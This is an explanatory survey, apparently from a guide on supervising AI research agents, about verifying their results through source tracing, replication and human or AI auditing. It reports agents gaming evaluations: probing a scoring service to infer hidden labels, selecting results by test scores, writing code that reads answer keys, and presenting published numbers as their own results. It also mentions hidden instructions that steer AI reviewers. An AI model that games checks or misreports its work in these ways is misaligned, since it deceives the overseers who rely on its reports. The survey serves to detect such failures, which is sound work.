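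Seven of this system's papers reported scores that failed verification, four of them because of the same mistake. Meng and colleagues call it cherry-picking, but one of the four reported a score that was too low, so at least some of these errors may have been carelessness.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested how much it helps to take this choice away from the model. They had AI models write reports on brain scans from statistics that were already final, and measured how much the numbers in repeated reports overlapped. The overlap was 61.1% when a program filled in a template but the model chose the values, and 98.5% when a program also determined which findings to report. The overlap measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model could produce the same wrong report every time.

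The researchers also checked accuracy on summaries of clinical trials. Among reports that gave a clear direction of effect, the template method reversed it in 17 of 119, for example by reporting an increase where the trial had found a decrease. The method with fixed findings made no such errors in 116 reports, largely because it received the correct direction in advance. A supervisor can use the same design for the blur experiment by specifying the rows and columns of the main table in the brief, before there are any scores to choose from.

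The program that compares the report with the records should also allow only rounding differences. ScientistOne, the system that Meng and colleagues built, tags each number with a line in the experiment log, and 627 of 639 numbers matched their lines under a check that allowed a difference of 5%. With that tolerance, a report could swap the baseline's 91.2 and the blurred classifier's 92.0, and both would still pass.

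The ledger should also include counts, such as the number of seeds and training passes. Under the grading instructions in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a write-up loses half its score if any number contradicts the records. Their example is a report that claims three seeds when the agent ran ten.

### When a number can't be traced

A checker needs to distinguish a number that conflicts with the records from one that is missing from them. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) uses separate labels for an exact match, acceptable rounding, a mismatched number, a mismatched setting and missing evidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme that has a label for claims that need human review.

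*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of four automated research systems in which missing evidence was much more common than contradiction. Of the 308 judgements in its tables about whether experiments supported a conclusion, seven found a confirmed mismatch and 59 could not be decided from the available records. These judgements cover conclusions of all kinds, not just numbers, but they are consistent with the results from Alfaqeeh and colleagues. A supervisor who treated every unverified number as false would discard a lot of good work.

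She should have a person check those numbers instead, starting with the ones that affect the conclusion. If the agent calculated a value while writing, a script can recalculate it and save it with its sources. If the value belongs to another run, the agent corrects the report, and the reviewer checks whether the conclusion still holds. If nobody can find a source, the number is left out of the report until a new run provides a source.

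This review goes faster when the records are well organised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inflated 25 of 50 claims from each of three research systems and asked AI auditors to find the inflated ones. They scored the auditors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an auditor finds most of the inflated claims and raises few false alarms. The best auditor scored 0.97 when it had the structured records of the researchers' own system, but 0.27 when it had only the report.

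Auditors missed some problems in the other two systems because the records were confusing. Only three of six noticed that a report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, because the dataset summary only pointed to another file that held the true value. Two of nine missed inflated scores where several summaries mixed results from different versions of a model. A supervisor can avoid both problems by having the harness save one results file per run, with the model version and final scores.

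### When a traceable number is still wrong

A number can come from the run that the report names and still be meaningless because the run was faulty. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of estimating a model's performance from a small dataset, and all eight showed exactly zero bias. The experiment had failed to make the methods behave differently. The system's paper still passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements in the log. In another attempt, a person told the system to check whether the methods produced different results, and the final paper contained a usable comparison.

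A correct number can also mislead if the report leaves out the result that explains it. In one of the brain-scan datasets that Fan and colleagues used, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between people with and without obesity. After the analysis adjusted for body mass index, only eight did. Since body mass index also defined the two groups, the larger figure can't show an effect of obesity separate from body mass. Their system therefore links the two numbers so that no report can give the first without the second.

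A report can also give a correct number but describe the method incorrectly. Meng and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw as a competitor to their own system and found that the described method matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers. They adapted AutoResearchClaw to their tasks themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But they also found that the agent writing the paper never saw how the code worked, which is a plausible cause of the mismatches.

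Tracing works only if the harness or the supervisor's own scoring program creates the result files. Otherwise, an agent could save an invented score and cite it correctly. Even then, a bug can make a traceable result wrong. If misaligned labels lowered the blurred classifier's accuracy to 75.6%, the report, the ledger and the log would all show 75.6%, and the supervisor would still need the test with known answers to find the bug.

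## Re-running and replicating the experiment

A number that traces back to its run is only as good as that run, so a supervisor may want someone to repeat the experiment. What a repeat can reveal depends on how much changes. Re-execution means running the same code on the same data again to see whether the same numbers come out. Replication tests the same claim with new seeds, independently written code or new data. The table goes from the smallest change to the largest:

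| Kind of repetition | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, data and seeds (re-execution) | Numbers that no run produced; edited result files; missing files or settings | Lucky seeds, bugs, leakage |
| Same code and data, new seeds | A result that depended on lucky seeds | Bugs, leakage |
| New code, written from the description by someone who has not seen the original | Bugs and leaks in the original code; steps missing from the description | Flaws in the data or in the description itself |
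| New data, or a larger model | Flaws in the original data; methods that only suit that data or model | Bugs, if the original code is used again |

### How a leak survives repetition

Suppose the supervisor of the blur experiment had let the agent split the photographs itself. The agent's program adds a mirror image of every photograph, which doubles the collection to 100,000 pictures. It then picks 80% of the pictures at random for training and 10% for testing. About 80% of the test pictures therefore have their mirror image in the training data. If the classifier gets 99% of those pictures right and 91% of the other test pictures, the agent reports an accuracy of 97.4%.

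Re-running the experiment with the same seed gives 97.4% again, because the seed determines the train-test split. New seeds produce different splits, but about 80% of the test pictures still have a twin in the training data. The scores might then be 97.3%, 97.5% and 97.4%, which agree closely enough to make the wrong result look dependable.

A second programmer, told only to add mirror images to the training data, would probably split the photographs first and measure 91%. The supervisor would find the bug by investigating the gap of 6.4 points. But if the programmer were told to double the collection and then split it, the new program would probably leak too. If the leak came from near-identical video frames in the collection, a new program that split the frames at random would also leak, but testing on photographs from another source would reveal the problem.

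Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, express the difference as an equation. They write a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε,

where μ is the average score the experiment would give if someone carried it out exactly as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is chance variation. Averaging over more seeds reduces the effect of ε but leaves D unchanged. In the mirror-image example, D is 6.4 points and ε is about a tenth of a point.

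### Reading the code as well as running it

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often rerunning an experiment leads to approving a faulty result. They used 96 repositories, each with a report, code and results from an automated research system called AutoSOTA. The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but in eight of those it did not match the report. An auditor that only reran the experiments would have approved all eight.

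Their own auditor, ReAgent, extracts the claims from a report, looks for the code behind each one and then runs the experiments. It caught seven of the eight by reading the code. Across all 96 repositories, 28 had a mismatch or similar flaw visible in the code. Ten used a substantially different method from the one reported, and seven leaked test data or labels.

The next table compares how well ReAgent and two other auditors found these flaws by reading. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts are calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 scores that Shen and colleagues report.

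| Auditor | Flawed repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged by mistake (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Code-reading method adapted from earlier work | 28 | 66 |

ReAgent was much less likely to flag sound work, but only 23 of its 39 warnings were correct, so a person still has to check them. Its true recall may be lower than 82%, because AI models proposed most of the candidate flaws for people to confirm, and any flaw that everyone missed was counted as sound code. All the repositories came from one system, so the rates may not hold for other agents.

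### What a run must save

Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of their 188 repositories because nobody could check them, 79 of these because the data or the trained model was unavailable. In one of the remaining repositories, a saved model file contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the experiment. It got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. ReAgent correctly labelled the result "blocked" rather than "mismatched", because a missing file doesn't show that the reported score was wrong.

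Missing records are common in published systems too. Most of the automated research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed release their code, and 71% release their prompts, but only 38% release seeds or execution traces, and some of those may have released only one of the two. The survey didn't test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could repeat may be even lower.

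To make a run repeatable, the harness should save:

- the exact version of the code, including any late edits
- the command, settings and prompts
- every seed, including the one that splits the data
- a fingerprint of the data and a list of the items in each set
- the versions of the software libraries and the type of processor
- the trained model
- the logs, with times, and the prediction for each test item
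- the script that turned the predictions into the reported score

Explanations also make experiments easier to reproduce. In the ReproBridge study, agents tried to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers. They used either the original researchers' released code or a package another agent had prepared. The package contained repaired code, a setup procedure, a launch script for each experiment, and a guide to the choices behind the experiments. Across four models, the package raised the average success rate from 76.4% to 92.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, while Claude Opus 5 went from 89.2% to 94.7%.

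In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate was 73.9% with the released code, 81.2% with the code, scripts and logs left over from another agent's attempt, and 93.0% with the full package. Removing any one part of the package lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. But building a package cost about $140 per paper, and agents would have to repeat all the papers roughly 8 to 13 times to save that much. A supervisor probably needs a package only for an experiment that others will build on.

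Preparing a package can also expose bugs. One paper's released program gave all 10,000 validation photographs the same label. Fixing the bug lowered a network's validation loss from 8.898 to 2.288, close to the 2.303 in the paper. But Wang and colleagues found that packages can pass on mistaken choices, so the supervisor shouldn't give one to an agent that is meant to work independently.

An experiment should be re-run on a clean machine. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test of whether agents can rebuild published experiments, deletes all generated outputs, restores only the submitted files, cuts off the internet and runs a single script, then counts only the newly generated results. If the old outputs were not deleted, the script might reload a results file and appear to confirm it.

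### How well agents repeat published experiments

Agents have become very good at running other people's code. In CORE-Bench, introduced in 2024, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must answer questions about the results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The maintainers then corrected grading errors, which raised the score to 95%, as they reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

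*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Agents' average stated confidence was 32%, although they succeeded 93% of the time, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor can therefore ignore an agent's own estimate of whether its reproduction worked.

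Writing the code from a description is much harder. In PaperBench, from early 2025, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers without the original code and receive partial credit. On a subset of papers, the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) reported 33.7% for its own system and 29.5% for Codex with GPT-5.5, using a newer grading model. *PAPERBENCHX* covers other sciences, such as chemistry and photonics. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten agents, fully reproduced 13 of its 93 experiments and earned 59% of the partial credit.

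In *RECLAIM*, the highest success rate of any agent fell from 41% when the code, data and trained model were all available to 27% when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15% when they had to write the code. The four agents tested were not the strongest of 2026. They also gave up early, with failed attempts using an average of 29% of their compute budget. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

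When an agent fails to replicate a result, the problem is often with the replication, not the result. Suppose 80% of results are sound, and an agent successfully replicates 40% of the sound ones and 5% of the faulty ones. A successful replication then raises the probability that a result is sound from 80% to 97%, while a failed one lowers it only to 72%. A small experiment with a clear brief should be easier to replicate than a conference paper, so a failure would be more informative.

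### When the agent knows the expected answer

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 221 results from 54 papers, given the papers' data and code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. The researchers had kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs, so these rates measure the agents' skill rather than how reproducible social science is.

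They also included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. The correct response was to point this out. The agents attempted each task three times under three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code correct on impossible tasks | Codex correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| Published paper added | 63% | 90% |
| Paper added, plus a nudge towards its results | 70% | 60% |

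The nudge told agents to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the paper. When agents went wrong, they tended to present numbers from the paper as their own results. Seeing the paper was enough to cause this in Claude Code, and the nudge made it no worse. Codex went wrong mostly after the nudge. With only 30 attempts per cell, the percentages are rough, but the drop from 100% is large.

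Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the nudge raised Codex's score across all 221 tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, mainly by making Codex give up less often.

The agents in the ReproBridge study could also see the published scores, and some matched them without measuring them properly. One agent measured a running time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Using the released code, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 869 matching scores in one evaluation, and an auditor built on Codex rejected 173 of them as invalid.

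To test how reliable such auditors were, Wang and colleagues had two people review 818 outcomes, of which 39 were invalid. The Codex auditor caught 31 of these (79.5%) and a Claude auditor caught 24 (61.5%). Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes. About 99% of the outcomes that the Codex auditor passed were valid, because invalid outcomes were rare in this sample. That share would be lower for an agent that cheats more often.

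### Setting up an independent replication

A replication is independent if the second agent is unlikely to repeat the original's mistakes and has no way to aim for its result. For the blur experiment, the supervisor can arrange this in five steps:

1. She writes a description of the experiment from her own brief. It covers the question, data, network, baseline and metric, and leaves out the original code, report and scores.
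2. She gives it to an agent built on another company's model, on a separate machine with no access to the original files.
3. She fixes the seeds and the number of runs, and writes down which result will count as agreement.
4. The agent writes its own code, runs the five tests for silent bugs, and lists every choice that the description left open.
5. She scores the trained models herself and only then compares the results with the original.

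Using another model family reduces the risk of shared mistakes. The ReproBridge audits provide weak evidence of this. Of 961 results that Opus 5 had produced from released code, the Codex auditor rejected 43 and the Claude auditor rejected none. On Gemini's results, the Claude auditor rejected about two-thirds as many as the Codex auditor (119 versus 173). But the ratio was similar for results from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the Claude auditor was not consistently more lenient toward Claude models. A different model helps less when the instructions are vague.

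The five people who produced ReproBridge's reference scores followed similar rules. They worked on separate servers, could not share scripts, and chose seeds before seeing any scores. They were not allowed to repeat a valid measurement just because it disagreed with the published one. When they replaced a faulty run, they recorded the reason.

The tolerance needs some thought, because exact equality is too strict. CORE-Bench at first marked some correct answers wrong over tiny rounding differences. Wang and colleagues accept a new score if it lies within

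t · s · √(1 + 1/5)

of the mean of five reference scores, where s is their standard deviation and t is 2.78 for a 95% interval. If this distance is less than 1% of the mean, they use 1% instead.

For the blur experiment, that rule would accept baseline scores from 90.3% to 92.1% and blurred scores from 91.1% to 92.9%. A replication in which both methods scored 91.5% would therefore pass, although blurring had made no difference. The supervisor should instead check the gain, and require it to reach the brief's threshold of 0.5 points rather than fall within a tolerance of the original gain. Even if the effect is real, the variation in the original five pairs means that five new pairs could plausibly show a gain anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8 points, so the replication should use enough seeds to detect a gain of 0.5 points.

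If the results disagree, the supervisor should look for the first point where the two programs differ. She can compare the number of training photographs, the loss before training and the predictions on the same test items. The cause may be an ambiguous description. In one ReproBridge case, a paper didn't specify how to combine four distances. An agent added them and reported 60, whereas the paper had averaged them and reported 15. The supervisor would spot such a difference immediately in the agent's list of open choices.

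### Testing the claim on new data and larger models

A method can work exactly as reported and still fail elsewhere. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong language model using only the labels of a weaker one. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

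The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and closed 0.23 of the gap to that score. The agents closed 0.97 of the gap within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That figure was doubtful because the agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, which effectively turned the test data into validation data. Some agents tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Some also worked out hidden labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose.

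The researchers therefore applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding datasets, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues attribute the coding decline to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

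The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives its earlier result as 0.78 of the gap recovered on the chat data, so the researchers may not have tested the best method this way. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly for Sonnet 4. A failure at this stage is hard to interpret because the original finding may be too narrow, or the new test may have been unfair to the method.

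The new data should come from a different source, not just a harder part of the same collection. In the mathematics dataset, agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on the harder test questions. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents optimised for several safety benchmarks at once, and their strongest methods generalised beyond those benchmarks.

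For the blur experiment, the supervisor could try a larger network and photographs of vehicles from another source, changing one at a time to see which one matters. She should use code that has already passed an independent replication, because a program that adds mirror images before splitting the data would leak between the training and test sets on vehicles as it did on animals. If blurring helps with animals but not with vehicles, the original result still stands for animals, and the report should limit its claim to them.

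## What human and AI reviewers catch

Replicating an experiment can take as many resources as running it the first time, so often a person or an AI auditor only reviews the work for faults. The supervisor has to decide which files to give the reviewer, whether the reviewer should be a person or a model, and whether a second reviewer would help.

### Reading only the report

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much an auditor misses if it sees only the finished paper. They needed papers with known faults, so they first tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, on a task they had invented. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had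 to develop a method that predicts the answer. Their underlying models could not have memorised the task because it was new.

The first experiment tested whether the systems favour easy benchmarks. Each system picked four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard they were. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. AI Scientist-v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best earlier score for each dataset, and 18% when it could not.

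To test for leakage, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had not trained on them should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, and did not always say so in their papers. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs.

In the third experiment, the systems had two equally valid metrics they could report, and the researchers had lowered the score on one by mislabelling certain examples. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately picked the more flattering metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric its instructions listed first.

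The clearest fault was selecting experiments by their test scores. Both systems choose from several candidates. The researchers swapped the candidates' test scores so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 then chose this candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before the swap. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

Luo and colleagues then collected 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without, and planted some of the faults by hand. An auditor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for the fault, either in the paper alone or in the paper, logs and code together:

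| Fault | Recall, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right in 51% of cases with the paper alone, about as often as a coin toss, and in 74% with the logs and code. Detection of leakage improved most, probably because the leak is visible in the code that splits the data. For selection on test scores, recall doubled and the false-alarm rate hardly changed, since the logs include the lower-scoring experiments that a paper leaves out.

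The 74% overstates how dependable the auditor would be in practice, because half of the projects had the fault. If only 20 of 100 projects had it, the same auditor would give about 16 correct warnings and 24 false ones. The auditor was also told which fault to look for. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a newer one would probably find more in the logs, though it couldn't make up for missing records.

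### Turning criticisms into tests

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and many colleagues, provides more evidence on text-only review. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies with code and data and reviewed one another's work. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a journal founded by one laboratory's agents. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

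The journal's referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An objection to a disclosed weakness may still be fair. But if referees raise it almost as often whether or not the weakness is disclosed, a supervisor can't use it to tell a misleading report from an honest one.

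When the referees stopped because their credits had run out, the editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a gap between the code and the claims in all three:

- A program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

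After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. With the leak removed, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the study.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. About half of the criticisms that referees had called major (77 of 156) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did a fifth of those they had called minor (24 of 120). A supervisor who ignored the minor criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of those that overturned a main conclusion.

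If a reviewer of the blur experiment objects that the whole gain comes from photographs of wolves, a script can settle this in seconds by recalculating the gain without them. The agent then needn't accept a mistaken criticism, as an agent in CMIP-Forge did. Such tests took little compute in the agents' laboratories, where most experiments used fairly small language models. If a criticism can only be tested by repeating a month of training, the supervisor may have to leave it unresolved and say so in the report.

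Scripts are less help with interpretation. Maier reports that audits reproduced every headline finding they tested by recalculating it from the saved files. Yet of 552 abstracts with a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, and a script that recalculated the points on that plot would have confirmed them.

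The records of an experiment also can't show whether its idea is new. The instructions for agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warn that an idea may already exist under a different name or may have already failed when someone tried it. A reviewer has to search the literature to find out.

### Giving reviewers the evidence first

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that reviewers start from an AI-written summary instead of the authors' text. Authors would submit their code, data and a short list of claims, each with the script that supports it. The journal or conference would run the scripts, and an AI system would use the results to write a summary that the authors could not edit. Reviewers would also receive a table linking every claim to its evidence.

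Chen illustrates this with a hypothetical program for scheduling network traffic. The claim that it reduces delays under bursty traffic is labeled "scoped", because the tests used only synthetic data. The claim that it maintains network capacity when packets are lost is "partial", because one baseline run failed. The claim that it works on real 5G networks is "unsupported", because no script tests it.

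A supervisor can ask a program or a separate agent for the same table before she reads the research agent's report. For the blur experiment, the table would list the gain of 0.8 points as scoped and the claim about seeing shapes first as unsupported. Chen has no data on whether reviewers find more errors this way. The results from Luo and colleagues make this plausible, but their auditor received the paper along with the records, so the results don't show whether the order matters.

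Text can also manipulate an AI reviewer. In *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) points to cases in which instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers. Luo and colleagues warn that automated research systems might do something similar, though they did not test for it. An auditor that works mainly from records the agent can't edit is less exposed to this risk.

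### People with and without an AI auditor

Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the British Medical Journal, who noticed two on average. In a 2008 trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers found fewer than three of nine major errors, and short training courses made little difference.

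Queen and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors in an agent's work. They had AI agents write a paper about an unfinished project in which the researchers' system, DiscoveryAgent, was predicting how mutations affect proteins. Language models then proposed 75 ways to make the paper misrepresent the code or logs. The researchers removed duplicates, easy errors and errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed, which left 36.

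Eight people were randomly divided into two groups of four. Both groups received the altered paper and the code, and had about an hour to list errors as they would in a conference review. One group could search the code by keyword but could not use any AI tools. The other also had the project's checkpoints, which record each step of the research, and an AI auditor with read-only access to everything.

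| | Paper and code, no AI | Paper, code, checkpoints and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person (of 36) | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

People with the auditor found 14 times as many inserted errors as people without it, but the group without it found only one. If that group had found one more, the ratio would have been seven. The group with the auditor probably did have a real advantage, but eight people are far too few to measure its size.

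The study also can't show how much of the advantage came from the AI. The group without AI had no checkpoints either, and some of the inserted errors misrepresented what the agents' logs contained. A third group with the checkpoints but no auditor would have separated the effect of the auditor from that of the checkpoints.

Even with the auditor, people found on average only about 10% of the inserted errors. Together, the four of them missed at least 22 of the 36. Some of their other 19 findings may also have been real errors, because a paper written by agents probably had faults besides the inserted ones. The rates are low partly because the easy errors had been removed, so they aren't comparable with those from the medical trials.

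A person can improve on an auditor's first answer. In one session, the auditor flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The auditor withdrew its claim after recognising that the two numbers measured different things. In another session, a participant asked the auditor to check the methods, and it found that the code used a different numerical precision from the one stated in the paper.

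Reviewers also need to know the subject. In a separate study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, treating all genes beginning with "CD" as relatives. The code worked as intended, but the families made no biological sense. An audit after the run found the problem, and Queen and colleagues conclude that experts still need to check such assumptions. In the same project, a biologist and the auditors re-examined a finding that certain influential genes are unusually good drug targets. The effect weakened once they accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene.

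Human review uses up some of the time saved by delegating work to an AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. So supervisors have good reason to let an AI auditor do some of the reviewing alone, if they know how many errors it misses.

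### Why measured recall ranges from 30% to 99%

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI auditors miss. Dong tested CrossAudit, a tool that uses one company's model to audit the work of another company's model. GPT-5.6-Terra read short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 110 were faulty, meaning they passed the tests Haiku had access to but failed hidden ones.

One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, counting a program as caught if any reading found a serious fault, and the eighth still added about two percentage points. The eight readings also wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% of the faulty programs but wrongly flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. If 20 of 100 programs were faulty, eight readings would catch about six of them, miss 14, and wrongly flag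 about 13 correct programs.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports much higher recall. Its benchmark, CRED, measures how well AI systems find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July a system the paper calls Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of roughly 90 within a year.

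Better models explain the rise within CRED but not most of the gap between the two studies, since CrossAudit's auditor also came from the GPT-5.6 generation. One likely reason is that the studies tested different kinds of error. CRED uses a codebook of known error types, and each claim in a paper, such as the source of the data or the size of an effect, can be checked against a fact. Dong's faulty programs had already passed one set of tests, and for many of those the auditor missed, the instructions left unclear what the program should do.

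The material matters as well. The same GPT-5.6-Terra auditor did far better on some of Dong's other tests:

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Results falsified in every file | 92% | 16% |
| Tables of scientific data | 46% | 3% |

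The two rows for scientific code describe the same programs, each of which carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor sometimes objected that the program did not solve all of it. Dong rewrote the description to name the single step as the task, and the false-alarm rate fell by almost half. Recall also fell, but by less. A supervisor should therefore tell an auditor which part of the work it is checking. Otherwise, in the blur experiment, an auditor that receives only the scoring script may object that the script never trains a classifier.

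Scoring can change the figures even more. The 99% in CRED is recall on papers with a single error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a useless auditor that flagged every paper for every type of error would have a recall of 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an earlier model to measure how many of the reported errors were real, so the number of false alarms that accompany the 99% is unknown.

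In Dong's results, the share of faulty programs caught depends heavily on what counts as a warning. When only serious findings counted, an auditor running Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fewer than 4% of the faulty general programs in eight readings. When any finding counted, it caught 59.1% in the same readings, with a false-alarm rate of 34.0%. Auditors' own confidence doesn't solve this problem, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found it too unreliable to show which papers no longer need a human reviewer.

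A false-alarm rate can also be wrong because some of the items assumed to be sound have defects. In the test with falsified results, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that Dong had built as correct. Eight of these warnings pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit, and four were mistaken. A supervisor who tests an auditor on work she believes is correct should read every warning before she counts it as false.

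### Errors that only a program or only a model finds

Dong's test on reported results shows why source tracing and an AI auditor work best together. Each item contained a small program, its log, a results file and a report. Ordinary code compared the reported numbers with the files, as it does in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number checker. The code flagged all 49 reports in which the files disagreed with one another, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

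The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. It usually read the program and worked out the answer itself. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where all the files gave 1,000. This worked because the programs were small. An auditor can't work out the accuracy of a trained image classifier by reading the code, so the supervisor of the blur experiment would have to rerun the scoring.

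Rerunning the programs missed four of the 74 faults because the true values were so close to zero that the comparison treated the changes as rounding. A supervisor can avoid this by setting the permitted difference relative to the size of the number.

The test on data tables gave a similar result. Dong gave each of 140 tables one of seven faults, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program with rules based on the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults, the AI auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. In one table, the average radius of three atoms was in the wrong unit. The auditor reasoned that the average could not be 1.6 picometres when the radii differed by up to 135 picometres.

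But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled among the rows. Finding either fault requires comparing many rows, which is difficult for a model that only reads the table. A supervisor therefore still needs a program to find duplicates and the test with known answers to catch shuffled values.

As in SciCoQA, natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of published papers with errors serious enough to need a correction. No model found more than 21.1% of those errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's warnings were right. Current models would probably do better, but CRED's 99% doesn't show that they would find the kinds of errors in SPOT.

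### Reviewers with the same blind spots

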